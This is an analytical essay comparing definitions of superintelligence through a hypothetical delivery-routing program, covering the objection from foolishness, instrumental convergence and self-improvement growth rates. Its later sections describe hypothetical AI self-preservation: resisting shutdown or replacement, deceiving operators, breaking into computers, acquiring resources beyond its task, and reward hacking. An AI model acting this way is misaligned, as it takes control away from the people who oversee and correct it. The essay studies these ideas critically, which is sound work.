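A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system in many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, notes that you can improve one by adding intellects or organising them better. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

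A faster computer would not turn the stage 3 program into a speed superintelligence. The program would plan deliveries sooner, but it still couldn't do everything a human intellect can. A million copies wouldn't make a collective superintelligence either if every copy had the same gaps. Extra speed and extra copies let a system do more with the abilities it already has, so the program would need a much broader range of abilities before either could make it a superintelligence.

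Whether a machine meets a definition can depend as much on whom it must outperform as on by how much. Good compares the machine with any one person, however clever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human, or even collection of humans, can. Its minimum example is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, thinking 100 times as fast as people and coordinating extremely well. These are much harder tests than Good's. Aircraft manufacturers regularly design airliners that no engineer could design alone, so a machine could be far better than any individual engineer and still be worse than a manufacturer.

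### The Google DeepMind bar

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, gives the most detailed comparison. It uses "AGI" for a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper names AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) and AlphaFold as systems that don't qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

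By the authors' standard, an ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. The authors compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. For a group of 30,000, it would have to produce a better result in about a year than 300,000 person-years of expert work would.

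The definition fixes the date because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a bar set at "whatever humans can do" would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI of their own and use it to solve the problem, which they could not have done by 2020 with the technology of 2010. The definition uses groups instead of individuals because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be hard to say whether that was one system or many.

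They also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of humans. This could be a much higher bar, because people working with AI might become far more capable. They decided against it, partly because the name could be misunderstood. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them, would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

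Nobody could carry out the comparison with 30,000 experts, because each task would take ten years and the experts would have to forget everything invented since 2010. But it is meant as an informal description, and it works well as one because it makes clear that beating the best dispatcher in the world, or even the best person in every profession, is not enough.

### Mistakes that nobody can predict

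Yudkowsky's standard is efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. The definition appears in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that he helped found.

*Epistemic efficiency* concerns what the agent believes. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow your reasoning and correct itself. Arbital compares this with the prices of heavily traded shares, which can turn out to be badly wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% move over the next month.

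An agent has *instrumental efficiency* if its strategy achieves at least as much, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip-making AI will follow a certain plan, and you think another plan would yield more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, either it won't follow the first plan or you have misjudged one of the plans.

Most chess players are already in this position with modern chess programs. If a program makes a move that looks like a blunder to them, they should assume they have missed something. According to Arbital, it was doubtful that this held for humanity as a whole, because even the best programs of the time sometimes made moves that looked like mistakes and were mistakes.

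An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in all domains, is "almost surely superintelligent". It doesn't have to outperform humans, because an agent that only ever equalled the best human suggestion would qualify. The standard is still extremely demanding, because the agent has to match the best suggestion from anyone, in every domain. Failures are also easier to notice than under Bostrom's definition. If a dispatcher notices that the stage 3 program always underestimates the traffic outside schools in the first week of term, the program isn't efficient even at deliveries.

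### How the routing program compares

The table applies these definitions to the routing program, a strong Go program and a large corporation. The last row is for a system we know only from its description in the original question.

| System | Good | Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares | Efficient relative to humanity | Morris and colleagues | *From AGI to ASI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: plans routes | No | No, though "domain-specific" might fit | At most in routing | Superhuman narrow AI | No |
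| Stage 2: also models traffic, staff and customers | No | No | At most in deliveries | Narrow, at a level that depends on its results | No |
| Stage 3: also improves its own code | No, if it can still only plan deliveries | No, if it can still only plan deliveries | At most in deliveries | Probably narrow | No, if it can still only plan deliveries |
| Stage 4: can do almost any task | Only if it far surpasses everyone at everything intellectual | Yes, if it is far better than people at nearly all of them | Only if people can't predict its mistakes | ASI, if it outperforms everyone at most of them | Only if it beats the huge groups of experts |
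| Go program | No | No, though "domain-specific" fits | At most in Go | Virtuoso or superhuman narrow AI | No, ruled out by name |
| Large corporation | Arguable | No | No | The scale covers only AI | No |
| Models its surroundings and improves itself | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Whether such a program is a superintelligence depends on how many kinds of task it can do and how much better than people it is at them. The description "It models its surroundings and uses the model to become a better optimiser" specifies neither, so it doesn't settle the question. A program that can only plan deliveries meets none of the definitions. A program with the breadth of stage 4 and a large enough margin over people counts as a superintelligence, although one that meets Bostrom's definition might still fall well short of Google DeepMind's.

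### Are an environment model and self-improvement enough, or even necessary?

An environment model and self-improvement are not enough to meet a definition of superintelligence that requires broad ability. AlphaZero had at least a simple form of both. It looked ahead by working out what positions its moves could lead to, and it became strong by playing against itself and learning from the games. It could beat anyone at chess, shogi and Go, but it could do nothing else. A better environment model and many more rounds of improvement could have made it play even better without giving it unrelated abilities, such as reading a contract.

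None of the definitions in the table requires self-improvement. Good infers the ability to design better machines from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but doesn't make it part of the definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes his argument that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which such a machine surpasses everyone, so it could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". A machine could have this ability without using it, because it might never try to design anything or its owners might stop it from changing its own code.

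Joshua Fox's *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* distinguishes self-improvement from superintelligence. An AI could improve itself but stop while still less capable than a human. Engineers could also build a machine that was greatly superhuman from the start but unable to improve itself. Fox thinks the second machine is the one to worry about, and that self-improvement matters because of what it might produce.

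It is less clear whether the definitions require an environment model. Morris and colleagues define their levels by capabilities, not processes, so a system could qualify however it worked inside. Legg and Hutter likewise accept an impossibly large look-up table as intelligent. But according to Arbital, an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as accurately as any human or human institution. In practice, a system would probably need something like an environment model to meet the other definitions too. It is hard to see how a real machine could outdo people at science or negotiation without being able to predict what would happen if it ran an experiment or made an offer.

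At least one scale explicitly requires both self-revision and an accurate world model. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten qualities. Level 4, "Full AGI", normally requires at least 0.60 for self-revision and 0.85 for the accuracy of the world model, which he tests by comparing the system's probabilities with what turns out to be true. His overall index is a weighted geometric mean, which is zero if any quality with a nonzero weight scores zero, so a system that never revised itself would score zero overall, however capable it was.

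Even here the two features are not enough, because full AGI also requires a score of 0.90 for generality, meaning that the system matches human professionals across all the families of tasks. Chojecki has a lower level called "self-improving AI", which requires measurable improvement in at least one domain for seven days in a row. That level also has a default generality threshold of 0.3, which the stage 3 program might not meet if it could only plan deliveries.

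I think a definition of AGI or superintelligence shouldn't require self-improvement, because that would exclude Fox's machine, which was superhuman from the start. The requirement makes more sense in a scale of autonomy, which is what Chojecki mainly set out to build.

### Is a large corporation a superintelligence?

A large corporation has both features in the question. It models its surroundings through market research and sales forecasts, and it uses its staff to make itself more capable by training people and reorganising departments. It can also do things no individual can. Since Good compares his machine only with individuals, a corporation has some claim to meet his definition. Its structure also resembles Bostrom's collective form. It consists of many smaller intellects and does especially well at problems that people can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately.

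Many intellectual activities don't divide like that. A corporation that wants a great poem can hire the best living poet, but the poem will be no better than that poet can make it. This seems enough to fail Good's requirement of "all" intellectual activities. Bostrom's collective form sets a higher bar still, because the system has to vastly outstrip any *current* cognitive system. Large corporations are presumably among those systems, so an ordinary one can't qualify. *From AGI to ASI* requires an ASI to beat a group about the size of a large corporation.

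Arbital separately argues that corporations are not superintelligences because they make predictable mistakes. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had recognised as a mistake for years. The mistake lasted because those investors had no way to make money by correcting it. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, you could get the best nuclear power plant that humans can imagine by paying one of them under a well-designed contract, but nobody expects that to work. Arbital is responding to people who say that corporations are the real threat and just as serious as machine superintelligence.

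Arbital states that an agent efficient in every domain is almost surely superintelligent, but this leaves open whether an inefficient agent could be superintelligent too. A commenter on the page argued that it couldn't. If a superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about and predicts its remaining errors better than people can, it will remove any error that a person could predict. This argument works only if the superintelligence is better at predicting its errors in every domain. Under Bostrom's definition it could have a blind spot somewhere, so one predictable mistake wouldn't prove that an agent isn't superintelligent. Corporations, however, make predictable mistakes in running their own business, which is what they ought to be best at.

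Another commenter accepted that a corporation isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but thought this missed the point of the comparison. The commenter argued that discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. Organisations also pursue things that the people around them don't want, so a good method for preventing that might be worth trying on AI, and vice versa. The commenter suggested that people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation than an idealised human. The reply was that the concept of efficiency is useful because it separates important superintelligences from much weaker things that people are tempted to treat as equally worrying.

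The case against calling corporations superintelligences is stronger than the case for it, and holds under every definition except, arguably, Good's. This doesn't refute the commenter's objection, which is about which systems are dangerous, because a system might be dangerous without meeting any of these definitions.

### Fox's definition for the purpose of risk

Fox tries to define only the kind of superintelligence that matters for the human future. He admits that he took the easy way out in earlier articles by describing an AI that far outdoes humans in all areas. Such a machine could certainly transform the world, for good or ill, but he argues that a less complete one could too. His example is a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except cooking fine cuisine. It fails Good's definition if cooking is an intellectual activity, but it could still cure cancer or conquer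 the earth.

An inability to cook wouldn't by itself disqualify a machine under Bostrom's definition, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. Fox also imagines a paperclip-making machine that can't understand how to prepare cheesecake or why the comedian Benny Hill is funny, and that tricks its way past everyone who tries to stop it. Suppose it also couldn't compose music, teach children or judge paintings. As the list of missing abilities grew, the machine would at some point no longer meet Bostrom's definition, but the people it had tricked would be no better off.

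Fox rejects consciousness and emotions as criteria because a machine about to turn the solar system into computer hardware would matter whether or not it felt anything. A formal score such as Legg and Hutter's, even if someone could compute it, would show only that an agent was smarter than people by that measure. He settles on a machine that is "able and motivated to outwit humans", meaning that it can achieve its goals even when we try to stop it.

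Fox has to explain why this definition doesn't include many ordinary things. An airport train will take a passenger to Terminal 2 even if they realise on the way that they need Terminal 1, and a virus spreads despite people's efforts to stop it. Fox answers that neither outwits anyone, because they don't achieve complex goals in complex environments. This easily excludes the train, but he doesn't say how complex the goals and environments must be. Nor does he specify how many people the machine must be able to outwit, although fooling one tired dispatcher is much easier than defeating everyone who might intervene.

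Fox's definition has an advantage over the others as a guide to which systems to worry about, because it considers only the abilities that would matter in a conflict. But the word "motivated" makes it partly a definition of goals. Fox acknowledges that a harmful AI and a helpful one may have the same architecture and differ only in their goals, and he adds the helpful kind as a secondary interest. His definition also adds little to an argument that superintelligence is dangerous, because a machine that is able and motivated to defeat us is dangerous more or less by definition.

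Fox's definition can reverse the usual ranking of the routing program's stages. Suppose the stage 3 program learned to deceive its operators, break into other computers and prevent anyone from shutting it down, to keep delivery costs low. It would meet Fox's definition even if it couldn't write a sonnet or diagnose a broken leg. A stage 4 program that could do both superbly, but let the firm switch it off at any time, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not the kind Fox feared.

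## What does ordinary usage demand that the technical sense leaves out?

Someone could agree with Bostrom about everything a machine can do and still refuse to call it superintelligent. When people call somebody highly intelligent, they usually mean that the person understands things. They may also expect common sense and perhaps wisdom, and they take it for granted that the person is conscious. The technical definitions are mostly about results, so a machine could meet them without obviously having any of these qualities.

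*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Twelve of the 18 in the dictionary group mention understanding or comprehension, and none mentions goals. Half of the AI researchers' definitions mention goals, and none mentions understanding.

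The psychologists' definitions vary more. Alfred Binet, who developed the first test resembling a modern IQ test, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, or good sense. Several others chose the ability to adapt to new situations. Robert Sternberg comes close to the technical sense by describing intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. Cyril Burt called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Only James Drever comes close to making consciousness a condition, by requiring that a person or animal be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour relates to an objective. The others were writing about people and animals, so they may have seen no need to mention consciousness.

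These dictionary definitions record how people describe one another, so they don't show whether the public would call a machine superintelligent if it had no common sense.

Legg and Hutter say that understanding is implicit in their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because an agent that understood nothing would fail in most of them. This argument is convincing if understanding is an ability, such as knowing what a customer will accept. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that understanding also involves an experience of grasping something.

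In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky dismisses the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". People already know how to judge and understand, so listing these skills doesn't explain how anything else could have them. He compares an IQ test for machines to a "Fly-Q" test for aeroplanes, standardised on the average pigeon. His dismissal is unfair to Sternberg, whose definition would fit a machine with little change.

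Yudkowsky also wants a definition to give credit for creative shortcuts. In real life, someone who is losing at chess can lift the opponent's queen off the board. Giving credit for such shortcuts widens the gap with ordinary usage, because a machine that carries out an instruction in an outrageous way may score well for creativity even though most people would say it had missed the point.

### A word that also ranks people

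Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling people intelligent describes their abilities, but it has also long served to justify their power. Aristotle thought that reason marked some people out from birth to rule, and that those who lacked it were natural slaves. European colonisers later revived this argument. The word "intelligence" was fairly obscure in English until the late nineteenth century, when the eugenics movement took it up. Lewis Terman, who expanded Binet's test for American use in 1916, predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

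Cave suggests that this history helps explain the fear of superintelligent machines. If cleverer beings are natural masters, a machine cleverer than us would be our master. He cites Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest voices in the debate are affluent white men, and adds that this group has the most to lose if something else claims to be more intelligent.

This may well explain why the fear comes so easily, but it can't show whether the fear is justified, because a machine's ability to take control of a power station doesn't depend on what Aristotle thought about slavery. Cave's argument is more useful as a warning that the word "superintelligence" can suggest that a machine deserves to be in charge, which the phrase "really powerful optimization process" does not.

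Cave also quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who writes that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership, altruism or many other things we value. Bostrom's early definition included wisdom and social skills, so the technical sense includes two things that an IQ test doesn't measure.

### Does it have to be conscious?

Bostrom deliberately left consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence. Vinding, in *Consciousness*, quotes his remark that the definition "leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious and has subjective experiences". It also leaves open whether the superintelligence is a digital computer, a network of computers or lab-grown brain tissue, among other possibilities.

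*The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* explains the older distinction between strong and weak AI. Strong AI is the idea that a machine could be conscious and genuinely understand things because it was running the right program. Weak AI aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require strong AI, so a good enough simulation would qualify.

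This neutrality lets people apply the definition without first agreeing on what consciousness is or which things have it. It also suits the question of danger because, as Fox pointed out, a machine could be a threat whether or not it felt anything.

The disadvantage of the technical sense is that it leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, which matters morally. If it were conscious, people might wrong it by switching it off or by making a million copies of it do tedious work. If it weren't, and machines like it eventually replaced us, there might be nobody left to enjoy whatever they built.

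In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) sets a higher standard, "full-spectrum superintelligence", which requires mastery of both the formal and the subjective properties of mind. He also calls this "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist known for making and trying psychedelic drugs. By this standard, a machine that had never experienced anything would have an enormous gap in its knowledge, however good it was at mathematics.

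Bostrom's "virtually all domains" might allow for a machine that doesn't know what experiences such as pain feel like, depending on how many domains this gap affected. The gap seems less important for existential risk, because a machine doesn't need to know how pain feels to predict that people will hand over their passwords to avoid it.

### The objection from foolishness

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, names the clash between the ordinary and technical senses. The "singularity paradox" is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". If someone ordered such a machine to make all people happy, any human would understand that this meant things like good health, money and loving relationships. The machine might instead kill everyone, since "all people are happy" is trivially true when there are no people. Or it might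 lobotomise everyone, fix permanent smiles to their faces with plastic surgery, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs. Similarly, the routing program could eliminate most of a firm's costs by stopping all deliveries.

Yampolskiy treats the paradox as a reason to worry and reviews proposals for controlling such machines. Others think it shows there is nothing to worry about. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have both made versions of this objection, and Loosemore (2014) develops it at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He quotes Bill Hibbard's response to Yudkowsky's story about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard pointed out that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

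The objection is partly practical, because to take over the world against our will, a machine would have to make thousands of good judgements about what people mean. It would need to read their emails, notice when a guard was suspicious and talk suppliers into sending it equipment. If it thought that "make people happy" meant "put them on a drip", it would probably make equally bad mistakes about guards and suppliers, and someone would stop it early.

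Loosemore also imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, and that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip is a perfect example. The disaster happens only if the machine answers, in effect, "I don't care". Loosemore thinks this commits the people who tell such stories to a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which holds that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may be wrong.

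But a superintelligent machine would know that it was fallible. Its abstract concepts wouldn't always fit the world neatly, its probabilities would contain errors, and limited resources would force it to cut its searches short. If it still treated its conclusions as beyond question, it would be contradicting itself. Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations together, as he thinks human minds do. He says critics who argue this way are only asking for consistency, and aren't assuming that machines will think like humans or share human values.

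He also accuses Legg and Hutter of trying to "legislate away" the common meaning of intelligence. In his view, scientists should replace an everyday definition with a more rigorous one only if the new one helps explain the old. He thinks their definition merely lets people call an incoherent machine intelligent.

### Knowing what people meant

In a well-known 2013 reply, Rob Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but denied that it would necessarily care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes the same reply to Loosemore. The machine would understand the protests about the dopamine drip, and would even realise that its programmers now thought they had given it the wrong goal. It would carry on anyway, because nobody had built it to do what its programmers wanted.

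Whether this answers Loosemore depends on how the machine's goal is connected to its understanding. Suppose the programmers define happiness by some fixed measure, such as a chemical reading from the brain. The machine may understand that this is a poor measure of happiness, but the drip will still get the highest score. It hasn't reached a false conclusion, so doubting its own reasoning won't change its plan. If the goal instead refers to happiness as the machine understands it, the machine should notice that hardly anyone considers life on a drip happy, and the plan would be a mistake by its own standards. Loosemore is right about this kind of machine, but his argument doesn't apply to one with a fixed measure.

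It may seem obvious that programmers should tie the goal to the machine's understanding. Bensinger thought this would be difficult because of the order in which things happen. Programmers have to give an early version of the machine its goal before it can understand much. They could tell it to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, with some test for what counts as a real intention. If the test were slightly wrong, the later machine would pursue the wrong thing very competently. Bensinger granted that if someone found a way to make a machine care about its makers' true intentions, the problem would be solved. (He also assumed that the machine would keep its final goal as it became cleverer, which some philosophers dispute.)

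Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump is an imaginary device that resets time until events satisfy whatever function its user has entered. It needs no understanding to do this. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the device has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids any future in which the user presses it, which is supposed to prevent the device from doing anything the user would regret. But as the user starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. The button stays unpressed, so the outcome satisfies the function.

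The device doesn't interpret what the user means, so it can't have misunderstood them. The story therefore shows that a literal result needn't come from a mistake. But the story doesn't answer the practical part of the objection, because the device works by magic, and a real machine would need to understand a great deal before it could do anything comparable.

People can also take instructions literally without being stupid. In a work-to-rule, employees slow work down by following every regulation to the letter, and their manager won't conclude that they misunderstand what the company wants. Excessive literalness tends to seem foolish because, in people, it usually comes from a failure to understand. We can't assume that it has the same cause in an unfamiliar kind of machine.

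### What language models change

Both sides were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Today's language models can usually work out what someone means by a vague request, and could do so long before anyone thought they were superintelligent. This weakens Bensinger's argument about timing, because developers no longer have to choose between writing a goal in code and waiting for a superintelligence to interpret their words. They can explain what they want in English to a system that already understands most of it. Loosemore can also point out that language models are neural networks, and so have more in common with the designs he favoured than with the logical reasoning machines he criticised.

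Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they learn from human writing, which carries people's values along with their knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong". Heylighen imagines asking a very advanced model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. He accepts that the model might consider techniques that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips, but he puts the probability that it would suggest using humans at zero.

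Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work without values to guide it. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the game can go roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. People and language models cope by ignoring nearly all of them, and he thinks their values help them decide what to ignore. A machine that judged everything only by its effect on paperclip production would never get through all the options.

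The chess example seems to count against Heylighen. AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and it coped with this enormous number of possibilities by learning which moves looked promising, without needing human values. He anticipates something like this reply when he says that such shortcuts usually work for only one type of problem. If he's right, the difficulty is how a machine learns shortcuts that work everywhere, and human values may not be the only solution.

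Heylighen's estimate of zero is also too confident. He says that a model's answers can seem to express different and even inconsistent values depending on the prompt, so some prompts may bring out bad ones. He also accepts that "reward hacking" is a real problem. This happens when an AI trained with rewards learns to exploit a loophole in the reward instead of doing what its developers intended. He warns that forcing a language model to maximise a single measure would encourage this. His argument is therefore more reassuring about models that mainly imitate human writing than about those that developers then train for high scores.

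Reward hacking doesn't prove Bensinger right either, because a very simple program can exploit a loophole without understanding what its designers wanted. A model that could correctly explain what its designers wanted and exploited the loophole anyway would be better evidence for his reply.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that an AI may not need to share our values very closely to follow instructions safely. It most needs the motivation to reject any opportunity to go rogue, and its other motives could be rather strange. On this view, a model's skill at interpreting instructions is welcome, but it doesn't settle the more important question of what the model does when it sees a way to get around them.

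### The name and the harm

People who raise the objection from foolishness may be drawing either of two conclusions. The first is that the machine with the drip shouldn't be called superintelligent. This is a claim about a word, and it is reasonable if intelligence includes what Binet called good sense. Bostrom might have to agree if the machine was too unwise to meet his early definition, which includes wisdom.

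The other conclusion, that no such machine would ever wreck the world, doesn't follow from the claim about the word. It also requires the premise that a machine that doesn't deserve the name would lack the power to do serious harm.

The premise is plausible for a machine that doesn't know what people mean, since it would struggle to outwit guards and persuade suppliers. But the machine Bensinger described knows what people mean and only lacks a motive to act on it, and nobody has shown that this would make it bad at planning or persuading. Con artists often understand exactly what their victims hope for, which helps them steal. Most people would call a successful con artist clever, though not wise or good, so intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't always require good intentions.

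"Common sense" can mean either knowing what people want or being sensible enough to act accordingly, which makes the two cases easy to confuse. Suppose the stage 4 routing program cancels every delivery to cut the firm's costs. If it did this because it didn't realise the owners wanted to stay in business, it would probably make other mistakes that gave them a chance to stop it. If it knew what they wanted but was built only to lower the cost figure, they could still call it stupid, but they would have no reason to expect it to be bad at anything else.

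## Can self-improvement make a narrow optimiser general?

The stage 3 routing program rewrites its own code but still only plans deliveries, while the stage 4 program can do almost anything. People who expect a stage 3 program to reach stage 4 on its own have two arguments. One is that a program with a good enough model of its own situation will find that other abilities help it cut delivery costs, and so will acquire them. The other is that each improvement makes the next easier to find, so the program's ability keeps growing until it covers nearly everything.

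### A chess robot that resists the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that, unless its designers are very careful, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and however the system works inside. A chess-playing robot cannot play while it is off, so it would rank letting someone switch it off very low among its options. It would rank rewriting its own code high, because a faster algorithm would improve every future game. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors. It could also copy itself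 and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the argument about the off switch, although adults at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom calls the general claim *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because reaching these makes success more likely for many final goals and in many situations. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017), which rejects Bostrom's conclusions, gives his list of these goals as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

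This applies to the routing program even if it has no fear of death. Suppose its model includes the firm's plan to replace it in March and predicts that the new planner will spend £40,000 a year more on fuel. Preventing the replacement would then save £40,000 a year, and the program would score that saving the same way as one from a shorter route. Renting a second server for £5,000 would also be a good plan if it saved £9,000.

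To prevent the replacement, the program might have to persuade a manager, and it would need an account and a contract to rent the server. Knowing driving times would not help with either, so a narrow goal can give a program a reason to learn about negotiation, accounting and law. Omohundro expects such systems to protect their goals, because a later version with a different goal would do badly by the present version's standard. The program could therefore end up with stage 4 abilities and the same narrow instruction it had at stage 1.

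But a system can have a reason to acquire an ability and still be unable to acquire it. Benthall makes this point about intelligence in general, saying that a system needs both the motive to improve itself and the ability to improve quickly. Omohundro's claims are less useful here because they are about "sufficiently powerful" systems. For example, he says it is hopeless to keep such a system from changing its own code, because it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve and perhaps build another agent to make the changes. That may be true of a system that can already build agents, but it doesn't explain how a program that understood only deliveries would come to understand operating systems.

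Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that the argument fails even for the chess robot. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its makers defined. Checkmate is a position on the board, and guarding a power cable is not a legal move, so more computing power would only let the program look further ahead at the same kinds of moves. This seems right about Deep Blue and the stage 1 routing program. The obvious reply, which the essay anticipates, is that someone can build a program with a wider search space. The stage 3 program's model includes its own hardware, so renting a server is one of the options it can consider. The objection still shows how much depends on what the makers let the program model and do. (Müller and Cannon doubt that a purely instrumental system, one that only finds means to a given goal, could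 look beyond its task at all.)

Heylighen denies that instrumental convergence applies to language models. He argues that living things have evolved to keep themselves going, whereas a language model produces outputs for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no urge to survive or compete for resources. That may be so, but Omohundro's robot has no such urge either. It avoids being switched off because that would stop it playing chess. Heylighen also argues that no machine could evaluate every possible action, but a program doesn't need to do that to work out that it can't plan routes without power. Choosing what to say to the manager would be harder, because there are countless options and the program would have no idea which to try without knowing a good deal about people.

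### A formula for the speed of improvement

The argument that improvements build on each other is easier to assess with some numbers. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his relation as:

> rate of improvement = design effort ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the design effort that goes into improving the system, which is different from the optimization power measured in bits. He uses "recalcitrance" to mean the system's resistance to that effort, or how hard it is to make the system smarter.

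Write I for the system's intelligence, R for its resistance and t for time. Suppose the system does all the design work itself and its effort equals its intelligence. Then dI/dt = I/R, and everything depends on how R changes as I grows. If the system starts at I = 1, four simple cases are:

- *R stays at 1.* The rate is I, so I = eᵗ. This is exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time.
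- *R equals I.* The rate is I ÷ I = 1, so I = 1 + t. Growth is linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.
- *R equals I².* The rate is I ÷ I² = 1/I, so I = √(1 + 2t). Each doubling takes four times as long as the one before.
- *R equals 1/I.* The rate is I × I = I², so I = 1/(1 − t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and I becomes infinite at t = 1.

The table gives the time each system needs to reach a given multiple of its starting intelligence.

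| Resistance | To reach 2 | To reach 10 | To reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| I | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| I² | 1.5 | 49.5 | 4,999.5 |

If the unit of time is a year, all four systems double within 18 months, so an observer might have trouble telling them apart at that point. Reaching 100 takes from just under a year to about 5,000 years, depending on the system.

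No real quantity becomes infinite, and *From AGI to ASI* says that natural limits usually slow such growth long before it gets near that point, so the curve bends into an S shape. Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no units for the formula's intelligence, effort or resistance, so it isn't clear what "twice as intelligent" means. If you measured a system by the logarithm of I, exponential growth in I would appear as a straight line.

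Engineers also help, especially early on. Benthall allows for this by writing design effort as αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is everyone else's. With constant resistance, growth is still exponential in the long run. If resistance rises linearly with I, the rate of improvement approaches a constant.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement each improvement leads to. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled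 every tenth of a second. The example shows that the delay before each further improvement can matter as much as its size, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. A program that can improve by rewriting its software gets its next improvement much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

He then describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would return 3, and adding those 3 to the 1,000 would raise the return to about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually, because any one AI contributes little compared with the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns quickly by improving its software or obtaining far more hardware.

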